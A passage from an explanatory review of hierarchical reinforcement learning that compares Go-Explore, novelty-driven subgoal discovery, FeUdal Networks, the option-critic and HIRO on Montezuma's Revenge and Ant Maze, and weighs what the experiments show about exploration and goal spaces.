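Go-Explore was then tested on a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on a target shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors, and the only reward was for putting the object on the target shelf. A standard flat learner never found the reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore learned to complete the task in 99% of trials. Its cells recorded the gripper's position, whether it was touching or holding the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where relevant, the positions of the door and latch. A designer writing a dense reward would probably start from much the same list. With Go-Explore, the designer doesn't have to weight these quantities against each other, but still has to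 choose them.

Montezuma's Revenge does not show that hierarchy is necessary. Random network distillation scored about twenty times as much as h-DQN without a list of objects, though it used at least a hundred times as much play. The first two versions of Go-Explore have no manager or worker either. The version that returns to a cell by playing the game is closer to hierarchical methods, because its policy is given a cell to reach, much as a worker is given a subgoal.

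### The objection to recreating whole scenes

Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris returned to the game in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (September 2026) with a hierarchical agent that discovers its own subgoals. When an agent finds something worth repeating, systems of this kind typically reward it for recreating the entire state it was in. They call this state-reaching and object to it, counting FeUdal Networks and Director, both covered in later sections, among the examples.

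They compare this with learning to ride a bicycle. A rider who has just balanced for the first time will try to repeat the speed and the balance, whereas a state-reaching agent tries to repeat everything, including the weather and the colour of the rider's shirt.

Treating each scene as a separate subgoal can multiply the number of subgoals very quickly. Suppose the explorer has reached a useful ledge. It may or may not be holding a key, each of two doors may be open or shut, and the number of lives left may take five values. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 scenes for the same ledge, before counting the skull's position or the score. The agent then has to learn the same jump many times. Each subgoal is also harder to learn, because the worker gets its reward only when all the irrelevant details match, and in a large enough world an exact match may never occur again.

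The subgoals in h-DQN do not have this problem. Reaching the key counts as success whatever else is on the screen, because a person decided that only the explorer and the key matter. Designers of other systems have avoided the problem by defining subgoals as map coordinates. Bagaria and colleagues say this sidesteps the question of which features matter, and they want the agent to learn the answer from experience.

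### How novelty becomes a subgoal

Their agent explores with the help of a network that estimates how often it has seen similar screens. If it has seen them about N times, the novelty score is roughly 1/√N, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent creates a subgoal as follows:

1. After a stretch of exploration, the agent finds the most novel screen. It continues only if the novelty of that screen is more than one standard deviation above the running average.
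2. It collects up to 15 much less novel screens from around the same time, to serve as a comparison.
3. The Segment Anything Model, a pretrained vision model, divides the novel screen into separate pieces, such as objects.
4. An attribution method estimates how much each piece contributed to the rise in novelty, and the agent keeps the pieces that score well above average.
5. The agent stores those pieces as a classifier, which checks later screens for a match and ignores everything else.

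The attribution step uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It adds the pieces in every possible order, records how much each one changes the total, and averages those changes for each piece. Suppose a sword alone and a pair of skulls alone each raise novelty by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.6. Whichever comes first adds 0.1 and the other adds 0.5, so each receives an average of 0.3, and the shares add up to the full 0.6.

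A simpler test would remove one piece at a time and measure the fall in novelty. In this example, removing either the sword or the skulls lowers novelty by 0.5, so their contributions would add up to 1.0, when there is only 0.6 to explain. Bagaria and colleagues use a version of this test in their two easier domains, where they expect features to contribute more or less independently. For Montezuma's Revenge, they use DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, because there are far too many combinations to calculate the values exactly.

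Each classifier defines a new option. The worker receives a reward when the classifier finds a match, and the option ends at that point or after 100 steps. If the agent triggers the classifier for one subgoal while trying to reach another, it can use that stretch of play as a successful example for the subgoal it reached.

The manager favours subgoals that the worker is likely to reach, that have led to points before, and that look promising to explore from. Once the worker reaches a subgoal, a separate policy explores for both points and novelty. Go-Explore works the same way, except that here the agent only has to recreate the part of the scene that seemed to matter.

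### What the experiments found

Bagaria and colleagues tested the method with image inputs in Montezuma's Revenge and two other domains. In MiniGrid KeyCorridor, the agent moves through rooms, finds a key and unlocks a door. In VisualTaxi, it picks up a passenger on a 10 by 10 grid and delivers them to one of eight destinations. Both of these tasks give a reward only when the agent finishes them.

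Three other agents served as baselines for the new method. The first, R2D2, is a flat agent that explores with random actions. The second is a flat agent that receives a novelty bonus. The third, Pixel Equality, is hierarchical and discovers subgoals the same way as the new method, but it counts a subgoal as reached only when the whole screen matches it almost exactly.

The new method had the best final performance in all three domains, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The flat agent with the novelty bonus did better than R2D2, which confirms that exploration was a large part of the difficulty. Pixel Equality beat the flat agent with the novelty bonus in KeyCorridor but did worse in the other two domains, so a hierarchy with badly defined subgoals can be worse than no hierarchy.

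That comparison does not show why Pixel Equality did badly. An agent here explores only after reaching a subgoal, so one that seldom reaches its subgoals also discovers fewer new ones. To separate the two effects, Bagaria and colleagues gave both hierarchical agents the same fixed set of novel screens from Montezuma's Revenge and turned off further discovery. Each agent built its own classifiers from those screens. Over four runs, Pixel Equality still scored 0, while the new method reached about 1,100. This is good evidence that checking fewer features makes subgoals easier to learn.

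The comparison with Pixel Equality is weaker evidence against the systems that Bagaria and colleagues criticize. Pixel Equality requires a nearly perfect match, whereas Go-Explore groups similar screens together and Director compares learned summaries of them. The experiments included neither system. The scores are also modest for this game. In their tests of different settings, Bagaria and colleagues describe 1,000 points or more as meaningful, while random network distillation averaged 8,152 in 2018. Their results support a better way to define subgoals, but do not show that a hierarchical agent is the best way to play Montezuma's Revenge.

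The classifiers recognized subgoals in new circumstances. In Montezuma's Revenge, each matched a median of 71.4 ± 11 states. One checked only whether the explorer was in a particular part of the screen, so it worked in several rooms despite different layouts, enemies and scores. The number of options grew quickly at first, then began to level off at around 200.

A subgoal with many matches is not necessarily useful, though. Standing in the same part of the screen may help in one room but not in another. The attribution can also keep details that seem irrelevant. One classifier responded to picking up a key while having exactly one life, although the number of lives doesn't affect how the explorer gets the key.

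The agent needed much less game-specific input from people than h-DQN did. Nobody built a detector for the game's objects or decided that the explorer should practise reaching them. But the agent still depends on a pretrained segmentation model to divide the screen into sensible pieces, and Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that this favours object-based subgoals. In the two simpler domains, they replaced the model with a method that finds outlines against a fixed background. They also set the thresholds for novelty, attribution and matching by hand. Performance in Montezuma's Revenge was not very sensitive to the novelty and attribution thresholds, although keeping more features generally worked better.

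Novelty can also lead the agent to choose subgoals it cannot control. Some of the classifiers responded to the positions of moving enemies, so the worker's reward depended partly on where an enemy moved. Bagaria and colleagues suggest estimating which features the agent can influence and discarding subgoals based on the rest, but they have not yet added this to the method.

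## FeUdal Networks and the option-critic: learning both levels from the task reward

h-DQN could solve the first room of Montezuma's Revenge because people had given it a list of objects to reach. Within a year, two research groups had dropped the list and tried to learn both levels of a hierarchy from the task reward. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained a set of options directly on the task reward, with no subgoals at all. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept the manager, worker and subgoals of the 1993 feudal system, but let the manager invent the subgoals.

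### Subgoals as directions

In FeUdal Networks, or FuN, the manager turns what the agent observes into a vector, the latent state *s*. A subgoal *g* is a direction in the space of these vectors. If the space had two dimensions, the subgoal (1, 0) would mean "increase the first number and leave the second unchanged". The real space has many more dimensions, and nobody specifies what each one represents.

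The worker's goal reward depends on how closely its movement matches the direction it was given:

goal reward at step t = (1/c) × Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i = 1 to c

The cosine is 1 if the latent state moved exactly in the subgoal's direction, 0 if it moved at right angles to it and −1 if it moved the opposite way. With the subgoal (1, 0), a movement of (3, 4) scores 3/5 = 0.6, and so does a movement of (30, 40), because the cosine doesn't depend on distance. The manager issues a new subgoal at every step, and each one covers the next *c* = 10 steps, so the formula averages the cosine over the last ten subgoals.

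Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as subgoals because a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many states. In the submarine game Seaquest, one subgoal made the worker swim up for air.

The manager learns from the task reward by the following rule:

change in g_t ∝ (R_t − V_t) × ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

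Here R_t is the return the agent then received, V_t is the manager's estimate of that return, and ∇ gives the change in *g* that would raise the cosine fastest. The update turns the subgoal towards the direction the agent moved over the next ten steps if the return was higher than estimated, and away from it if the return was lower. The manager can therefore be trained without using the worker's individual actions, provided the worker mostly moves in the direction of the subgoal.

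Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected a simpler design, which would train the whole network at once and let the worker's errors adjust the manager, because the subgoals would then be arbitrary internal signals with no meaning as directions.

FeUdal Networks also relaxes the old rule of reward hiding. The worker maximizes the task reward plus α times the goal reward, where α is set between 0 and 1, so it can learn to earn task reward even when the manager's directions are poor.

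### FuN against a flat agent

The main baseline was a flat agent with an LSTM, a neural network with memory. It had about as many parameters as FuN and used the same learning algorithm. Vezhnevets and colleagues ran each method 100 times with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average of the five runs with the best final scores.

In Montezuma's Revenge, FuN solved the first room in fewer than 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. The LSTM agent needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, then stayed there until about 900 million. Some of FuN's subgoals in the first room matched useful waypoints, and two were in roughly the same places as the ladder and key that people had chosen for h-DQN.

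Results on ten other Atari games were mixed. FuN did much better on Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, and its best version scored seven times as high as the others on Frostbite. Every LSTM agent failed completely at Enduro, a racing game in which the player must drive for some time before scoring. The two methods tied on Hero and Space Invaders, and the LSTM agent won on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that a manager helps little on Seaquest and Breakout because those games reward short-term play.

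They also tested memory in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. In one task, the agent had to find a hidden platform in a pool and return to it from new starting points. FuN searched at various distances from the centre, then circled at the distance where it had found the platform. The LSTM agent circled at roughly the same distance throughout and didn't seem to use its memory. FuN learned faster and finished with a higher reward on all the memory tasks.

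### Does the worker need its manager?

Vezhnevets and colleagues concluded that FuN makes long-term credit assignment and memorization easier. Five years later, Hafner and colleagues wrote that attempts to learn hierarchies directly from sparse rewards, such as FuN, had had limited success. They also questioned whether the manager helped, since these attempts had to give the worker the task reward.

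The objection is reasonable, since a worker that receives the score could learn the task mostly without the manager's help, but one of FuN's own tests counts against the strongest version of it. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a worker on the goal reward alone, and it did better than most of the other altered versions of FuN, though worse than the full system. Because this worker never received the score, it could learn to raise it only by following the manager, so the manager's directions must have contained useful information. A version with the same network but no goal reward, whose manager learned through the worker's errors, did considerably worse than full FuN.

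It is less clear that FuN's advantage came from planning further ahead. Cutting the manager's horizon from ten steps to one hurt performance less than most of the other changes. The manager also needed a special "dilated" LSTM, which updates one tenth of its memory at each step and so retains information for longer. With an ordinary LSTM in the manager, FuN failed badly. (Better memory cannot be the whole explanation, because a flat agent with the dilated LSTM generally did worse than the ordinary flat agent.)

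In the Montezuma's Revenge comparison, the two agents also had different discount factors, 0.999 for FuN's manager and 0.99 for the LSTM agent. A reward 300 steps away therefore keeps 74% of its value for the manager but only 5% for the LSTM agent. On the other Atari games, Vezhnevets and colleagues tried both discount factors for each method, so those results are better evidence that the manager helps. However, all the curves show the best five runs out of 100, so they are weak evidence of typical performance.

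The curves support a modest version of the original claim. The manager helped on about half of the Atari games and on the memory tasks, compared with one particular flat agent. The curves do not show that a hierarchy can solve sparse-reward tasks that flat agents cannot. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues' flat agent came close to FuN's best score even without an exploration bonus.

Hafner and colleagues gave Director's worker only the goal reward, so Director's successes depend on the manager, but they found that adding the task reward improved performance. A designer who wants the highest score may therefore prefer to give the worker both rewards, although that makes it harder to tell what the manager contributes.

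### How the option-critic learns options

In the option-critic, the designer chooses the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy, its termination condition and the higher-level policy that chooses among the options. It trains all three to increase the return on the task, with no goal reward.

To train an option's policy, the agent estimates the value of each action while that option is running, then makes the better actions more likely. The value includes all the task reward that follows, even after the option has ended, so an option gets no credit merely for reaching a particular state.

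To learn when an option should end, the agent compares carrying on with choosing again. Suppose it arrives in state *s′* while running option *o*, which ends there with probability β. The value of its situation is

U = (1 − β) × Q(s′, o) + β × V(s′)

where Q(s′, o) is the value of carrying on with the option and V(s′) is the value of letting the higher-level policy choose again. Raising β by a small amount changes U by V − Q times that amount. The training rule therefore moves β in proportion to −A, where A = Q − V is the advantage of carrying on. If carrying on is worth 5 and choosing again is worth 4, β goes down and the option tends to last longer. If the values are the other way round, β goes up.

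Bacon and colleagues tested this in Sutton and colleagues' four-room grid. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal, and the option-critic recovered faster than two flat agents. With four or eight options, the options were more likely to end near the doorways, which Sutton and colleagues had chosen by hand. On Atari, with eight options, the agent beat the original DQN in three of four games. These results seemed to show that useful options could emerge from the task reward alone.

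### Why the options collapse

Bacon and colleagues also noticed that the options tended to get shorter during training. They said this was to be expected, because primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process.

The training rule makes the problem worse. Suppose three options have values of 5, 4.9 and 4.8 in some state, and the higher-level policy always picks the best. Then V is 5. The second option has an advantage of −0.1, so its β goes up, while the best option has an advantage of zero, so its β stays the same. No option can be worth more than the best one, so the rule can raise β but never lower it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, add that noise in the value estimates quite often makes another option look better during training, which makes the current option more likely to end.

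If every option ends after one step, the higher-level policy makes a decision at every step, just like a flat agent. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a second form of collapse, in which one option learns to do the whole task and the agent ignores the others, so the agent is again flat.

The task reward does not discourage either outcome. Suppose the best route to a goal takes 24 steps. An agent can follow it with one option for all 24 steps, with three options for eight steps each, or by choosing a new option at every step. It takes the same actions and gets the same return in each case, even though only the three-option version divides the task into useful parts.

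### Charging the agent for switching

Bacon and colleagues addressed this by adding 0.01 to the advantage, so that an option continues unless choosing again is better by more than that. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) developed this into a deliberation cost in *When Waiting is not an Option*. The agent receives a penalty, η, each time an option ends, on the grounds that deciding what to do next takes computation. The rule for β then uses A + η in place of A.

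Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues 90% of the time.

Without the charge, the probability of ending an option soon rose to 100% in the Atari games Harb and colleagues tried. With it, options lasted much longer. In Amidar, where the player moves around a grid of paths, they ended mainly at intersections, where there is a real choice to make. Scores usually improved too, but they depended heavily on η:

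| Switching cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

These agents considered only the immediate charge when learning when to end an option. Agents that also took later charges into account had more erratic results. On Asterix, their scores ranged from 700 at η = 0.01 to 8,700 at η = 0.025, and on Hero the agent with η = 0.005 scored zero. Some of this variation is probably noise between runs.

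Harb and colleagues note that the effect of η depends on its size relative to the state values, so games with many large rewards need a larger η. The deliberation cost is therefore another reward term whose weight somebody has to tune, like the penalties in the quadruped's reward. Although the option-critic doesn't need specified subgoals, fixing its collapse this way takes a little reward engineering.

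### What later work found

Harutyunyan and colleagues say that results with the deliberation cost depend heavily on the value chosen for it. They trained each option to end in a small, predictable set of states, rather than using the task reward to decide when it ends. They still used the task reward to train the options' policies.

*A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture* (Leal, Melchiades and Ramos, 2025) makes the charge fall as an option lasts longer. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) compared this with other versions in the four rooms, and its results show that longer options do not necessarily help the agent. Options lasted 1.46 steps on average in the original option-critic and 1.73 or 2.33 with a fixed charge, depending on its size. With the flexible charge they lasted 27 steps, but the agent took about 69 steps to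 reach the goal, compared with 27 for the original.

Ammoura and colleagues also show that an agent cannot learn the charge from the return, because every charge reduces the return and the agent would set it to zero. The same gap in the task reward allows the options to collapse. They instead train the charge to match the difference in value between the current option and the best alternative, so the charge is larger when the agent abandons an option that is clearly better. Their agent took the shortest routes of the versions compared, about 19 steps, but its options still lasted only three steps on average.

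*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) questions whether the original agent benefited from options that last more than one step. In the four rooms, the option-critic does better when it has more options. This improvement remained when Liu and Jing forced every option to end after one step, which removes any benefit from sticking with an option. In a version of the task that penalizes the agent by 1 per step, going from one option to eight cut the expected journey from 963 steps to 117 when the agent learned when to end options, and to 123 when every option ended after one step.

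They trace the improvement to a fault in the original settings, which multiply each advantage by 250 before it affects an option's policy. Even a tiny early advantage can make an option commit to one action in a given state and never try the others. In a typical option, this left about three fifths of states with a bad action. Adding options reduced the probability that all of them were bad in the same state from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, though it did not fix any individual option.

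If this explanation is right, better exploration should make the extra options unnecessary. Liu and Jing tested this on the original sparse-reward task by making the agent take a random action 10% of the time in the second half of training. With a single option, the expected journey fell from 307 steps to 55, and it improved in all 350 runs. With eight options and no extra exploration, the journey was 56 steps. An agent with one option is a flat agent, so a small change to exploration achieved as much as the extra options did. The grid is tiny, and the result may not carry over to Atari, but Bacon and colleagues first demonstrated the option-critic on this task.

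### Before the first reward

Both systems have a more basic problem when the task reward is sparse. If its value estimates start at zero, the option-critic, like Q-learning, learns nothing until it first finds the reward. Until then, it estimates the same value for continuing an option as for ending it and choosing again, so the options don't change.

FuN has a slight advantage because its worker gets a goal reward from the beginning. The worker can learn to keep moving in whatever direction the manager sets, which may take it further than random actions would. This could have helped in Enduro. But the manager learns only from the task reward, so it can't learn which directions are better until the agent has scored.

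FuN could learn Montezuma's Revenge because even an agent playing at random occasionally finds the key. Its success there is therefore better evidence of learning quickly from rare rewards than of finding them. In the 24-step task from the first section, the option-critic would take about as long as a flat agent to succeed for the first time.

To choose useful subgoals before then, an agent needs guidance besides the task reward, such as h-DQN's list of objects or the novelty score in Bagaria and colleagues' agent. Director's manager receives an exploration bonus for the same purpose.

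## Ant Maze: goal spaces chosen by the designer

In FeUdal Networks, a subgoal was a direction in a space the agent was still learning, so early in training it meant very little. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2018) avoided this problem by expressing subgoals in readings the simulator already supplies, such as the robot's position. Its agent, HIRO, learned to cross a maze in which a non-hierarchical agent made almost no progress. Ant Maze became a standard test for hierarchical agents, and later versions use camera images or recorded data.

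### The maze

The ant is a simulated robot with four legs and two motors in each leg. The agent sets all eight motor torques ten times per simulated second, for 500 steps. It receives the position and velocity of the body and joints, the time, and the target's location. It doesn't receive the maze's layout, so it has to learn where the walls are by colliding with them.

The corridor is 8 units wide and shaped like a U lying on its side. The ant starts at (0, 0), and the test target is at (0, 16), on the other side of a wall. The path along the middle of the corridor goes through (16, 0) and (16, 16) and is 48 units long. An attempt succeeds if the ant is within 5 units of the target at the last step.

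The task reward is dense but misleading. At every step, it is minus the straight-line distance to the target, so the ant gets −16 at the start, about −22.6 at the first corner and −16 again at the second. For two thirds of the route, it therefore gets less reward than it would by staying at the start. An ant that always moved to reduce the distance would walk up to the nearest wall, about 12 units from the target, and stay there. Training is easier than the test because each training attempt has a random target, and some of these are close by.

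Nachum and colleagues run each episode for all 500 steps even if the ant falls over, so it can't escape the negative rewards by falling.

They also built two harder tasks with the same kind of reward. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and the target. Walking straight ahead jams the block in the way, so the ant has to go around and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the ant must push a block into a chasm and walk across it. A fourth task, Ant Gather, already existed. Its reward is 1 for each apple the ant collects and −1 for each bomb.

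### How HIRO works

HIRO has a manager and a worker. Every ten steps, or once per simulated second, they do the following:

1. The manager reads the state *s* and outputs a subgoal *g*, the change it wants in each position reading over the next ten steps.
2. At each step, the worker chooses torques based on the state and the subgoal.
3. After each step, HIRO subtracts the movement so far from the subgoal, so that the target stays in the same place. The new subgoal is s + g − s′, where s′ is the new state.
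4. The worker receives −‖s + g − s′‖, or minus the distance still to go.
5. At the end of the ten steps, the manager receives the sum of the task rewards.

Suppose the manager sets a subgoal of moving (5, 0) on the map and the ant moves (0.3, 0.1). The remaining subgoal is (4.7, −0.1), and the worker's reward is about −4.7. The worker gets a useful signal from the first step, even if the manager's subgoals are still random. The worker never receives the task reward, as in the reward hiding of the 1993 feudal system.

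The subgoal includes every position reading (the body's three coordinates, its orientation and its joint angles) but no velocities. Nachum and colleagues present this as a generic choice that needs no manual design of the goal space, but the distance formula still gives some readings more weight than others. Suppose the ant ends up 5 units from the requested place, with all eight joints off by 0.5 radians. The squared errors are 25 for place and 8 × 0.25 = 2 for the joints, so place accounts for 93% of the total. If the simulator measured length in units ten times as large, the squared error for place would be only 0.25, and the worker would mostly be learning to match the requested joint angles.

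The designers also set the range of the manager's goals by hand, allowing up to 10 units along each map axis but only 0.5 units of height. They hide the map coordinates from the worker, presumably so that a gait learned in one part of the maze works everywhere else.

### Correcting old experience

HIRO stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly, so it needs much less simulated time. However, the manager's stored experience goes out of date as the worker improves. Early in training, the manager may set a goal 5 units forward, and the worker may roll 1 unit to the left. Once the worker can walk, the same goal produces a very different result.

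HIRO keeps the actions and results in the record but changes the request. It looks for a subgoal that would lead the current worker to take the recorded actions, and gives each candidate *g̃* a score:

score = −½ × Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

Here aᵢ is the recorded action at step *i*, and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state given the candidate subgoal. HIRO scores ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It relabels the record with the best one. In the example, this would probably be close to "1 unit left".

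Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original request and weighting each record by how much more or less likely the current worker is than the earlier one to take the same actions. These ratios multiply over ten steps. If the current worker is twice as likely to take each action, the record counts 1,024 times as much, and if it is half as likely, about a thousandth as much. Learning from such uneven weights did not work well.

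The relabelling is only approximate. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that even with the best candidate, the current worker won't choose exactly the recorded actions, so it would reach slightly different states, and the errors accumulate over the ten steps.

### What HIRO achieved

Nachum and colleagues ran each method ten times, each for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of simulated time, and averaged the scores of the best policy from each run. They tested versions of HIRO with some parts replaced by their equivalents from FeUdal Networks (FuN). They also compared HIRO with SNN4HRL, which first trains varied skills and then a manager to choose among them, and VIME, a flat agent with an exploration bonus.

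| Method | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall | Ant Gather (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 99% | 92% | 66% | 3.02 |
| HIRO with a learned goal space, as in FuN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.03 |
| HIRO with a reward for direction, as in FuN | 16% | 6% | 7% | 0.85 |
| HIRO with all the FuN changes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.01 |
| SNN4HRL | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1.92 |
| VIME | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1.42 |

The second row is the most informative because it differs from HIRO only in its goal space, yet success in the maze falls from 99% to zero. The fourth row is weaker evidence against FuN itself. FuN's code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues rebuilt its main ideas inside HIRO and left out its special memory, which these tasks don't need.

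They also tried the option-critic in several forms, but none worked reasonably well. They attribute this to training the options on the task reward alone, which makes it hard for the ant to learn to walk.

Relabelling mattered less than the goal space. Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks, though noticeably worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Nachum and colleagues also tried freezing the worker after 2 million training steps, so that the manager's records never went out of date. This beat HIRO on Ant Gather, which they took as a sign that the relabelling could be better. It did worse on the navigation tasks, where the worker needs to keep learning as the ant reaches new places.

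### Why coordinates work and pixels do not

With map coordinates, the distance to a subgoal falls steadily as the ant approaches, at least if no wall is in the way, but with raw pixels it does not. If a picture of the maze from above shows the ant as a single black pixel on a white floor, the current picture and the subgoal picture differ in exactly two pixels, where the ant is and where it should be. The distance between the pictures is therefore √2 whether the ant is one pixel away or fifty, and it drops to zero only on arrival, which makes the worker's dense reward sparse again.

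If goals are images from a camera mounted on the ant, a slight turn can change almost every pixel even though the ant hasn't gone anywhere. The manager would also have to produce a whole target image, including details irrelevant to where the ant should go.

Much of HIRO's success comes from its designers knowing that the agent's position matters and that the simulator can provide it. In an appendix to *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this, describing HIRO's original goal space as a type of oracle. That goal space performed about as well as plain map coordinates when the agent's observations included coordinates, and much worse when the researchers replaced the coordinates with images.

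### Learning the goal space from a small map

In that follow-up, the agent learns to summarize each state as two numbers, which serve as its coordinates in the goal space. One network converts a state into a point in this space. A second network, trained together with the first, takes the current state and the next ten actions and predicts the point the agent will reach. Training pulls each prediction towards the points the agent went on to reach and pushes it away from points for states picked at random from past experience. Without the push, the networks could make perfect predictions by mapping every state to the same point.

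The method favours features that the agent's actions change predictably over ten steps. A more common approach, training a network to compress and then reconstruct each observation, did badly outside the simplest tasks because the network has to preserve everything, including fast and mostly irrelevant joint movements.

Nachum and colleagues also derived a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by using a learned goal space. Suppose that for every ten-step behaviour, some subgoal makes the worker reproduce it with an error of at most ε. The error measures how much the probabilities of ending up in various states differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss in value is then at most about 2,070 × ε × R, where R is the largest possible reward for a single step. Since values cannot differ by more than 200 × R, the limit is useful only if ε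 is below about 0.1. It also requires this accuracy in the worst case, whereas training reduces the average error on recorded experience. The theorem therefore supports the choice of training rule more than it guarantees how well the trained agent will perform.

In the image version of the tasks, Nachum and colleagues replaced the ant's map coordinates with a 5 by 5 pixel view from above. Each pixel covers an area as wide as the corridor. The view has one channel each for walls, movable blocks and chasms, so it is more like a small labelled map than a photograph. The agent still received the readings from its limbs.

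From this input, the method recovered something close to the ant's real map coordinates. Outside the simplest tasks, it was the only method of learning a goal space that came near the performance of true coordinates. A goal space learned in the maze also worked in a reflected maze and in Ant Push. When the task was to push a small block through the corridor, the learned numbers depended more on the block's position than on the ant's, although nobody had specified that the block mattered.

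The designer still had to choose the number of goal dimensions. Two dimensions suit movement on a floor, but they don't let the manager set separate goals for the ant and the block. The task reward also used the true distance to the target, so the simulator still had to supply coordinates, even though the agent didn't receive them.

### Learning from missed subgoals

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced another way to train a manager and worker together. The system can have more than two levels, and each level is trained as if the one below it were already perfect.

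Suppose the manager sets state A as the worker's goal, and after five steps the worker ends up in state B. Levy and colleagues' method stores the attempt as if the goal had been B. This record stays valid as the worker improves, because a perfect worker given that goal would have reached B. HIRO instead searches for a goal that would lead the current worker to take the same actions.

The system also changes goals in hindsight. Each level gets −1 for every decision that doesn't reach its goal and 0 for one that does. An unskilled agent almost never gets the 0, so the system stores copies of each attempt with the goal replaced by a state the agent reached. Every attempt then contains at least one success, so the system doesn't need a dense reward.

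With these two changes, the manager learns only from subgoals that the worker reached within its step limit, so its value network may overrate distant ones. To prevent this, the system sometimes tests a subgoal by having the worker pursue it without random exploration. If the worker fails, the manager receives a penalty equal to the step limit, for example −5 for a limit of five steps.

In all their tasks, three-level agents learned better than two-level agents, which learned better than flat ones. The two-level agent also clearly beat HIRO at balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm and walking the ant to a target, but none of these tasks was Ant Maze. HIRO lacks both the hindsight goals and the new way of handling a changing worker, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. When Nachum and colleagues added randomly relabelled goals to HIRO's worker, it learned faster at first but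 soon stopped improving.

Levy and colleagues describe the subgoals as full states, which for the ant means joint positions and velocities, so the designer doesn't have to choose a few important variables. The designer also no longer has to write a dense reward, but still has to define success by supplying a state description in which "reached" has a clear meaning and deciding how close the ant must get.

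### Was it the hierarchy?

A year after HIRO, some of the same researchers asked why it worked. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested four explanations on Ant Maze, Ant Push and two block-pushing tasks:

- The manager makes fewer decisions, so rewards travel back through them faster.
- The agent commits to each subgoal for several steps, so it explores further.
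- Values are easier to learn for actions like "go two units left" than for joint torques.
- Random choices of places to go are more useful for exploring than random torques.

The manager used separate intervals for learning and exploring so that the two explanations based on time could be tested separately. Both intervals were usually ten steps. A learning interval of more than one step was essential in Ant Maze and Ant Push, but lengthening it further brought no consistent benefit. Longer exploring intervals tended to help in every task except Ant Maze. Even when the manager chose a new subgoal at every step, the agent often made more progress than a flat one, so longer intervals could not explain the whole advantage.

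They next trained a flat agent on a mix of 30% HIRO's experience and 70% its own, so it could benefit from HIRO's exploration without having a manager. It did about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in Ant Maze, provided it learned from the sum of rewards over three steps instead of one. A flat agent with the same three-step rewards but only its own experience made almost no progress. This is strong evidence that HIRO's main advantage was the experience it collected.

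The three-step rewards may also have helped by making the agent more far-sighted, because Nachum and colleagues' formula discounts only once every three steps.

Finally, they tried to reproduce the exploration without a hierarchy. One method trains two flat agents, one to earn the task reward and the other to reach randomly chosen places, and switches between them every few steps. The other trains five flat agents on the task reward and switches among them at random. Each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, including Ant Maze. The first fell short on one block-pushing task and the second on Ant Push.

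Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. Liu and Jing's later experiments on the option-critic also suggest this. However, the first of the two flat methods still relies on map coordinates, because one of its agents practises reaching places on the map. It shows that the manager is often unnecessary if the goal space is good. The five-agent method is better evidence against the need for subgoals, since none of its agents pursues any.

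The study covered only a few designs and did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks. Its tasks, taken from earlier papers, give the agent a distance-based reward at every step. Nachum and colleagues note that sparser rewards may require other kinds of exploration. Switching among five agents that all seek the task reward would help little if none of them had ever received it.

### Choosing predictable subgoals

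Current research on these mazes is mostly about how the manager should choose among subgoals. Srivastava and Jerath (2026) argue in *S3* that a manager should prefer subgoals that the worker reaches reliably. If the worker sometimes gets stuck in a narrow doorway but always reaches a nearby junction, the manager should usually choose the junction.

Stable subgoal selection trains a network to predict where the worker will be ten steps after receiving a subgoal. The network predicts a range of outcomes, including separate clusters such as "crossed the bridge" and "fell off". The manager receives an extra reward equal to the change in a potential, which is −β times the total variance of the prediction. β is another weight that someone has to tune, and a larger value favours predictable subgoals more strongly.

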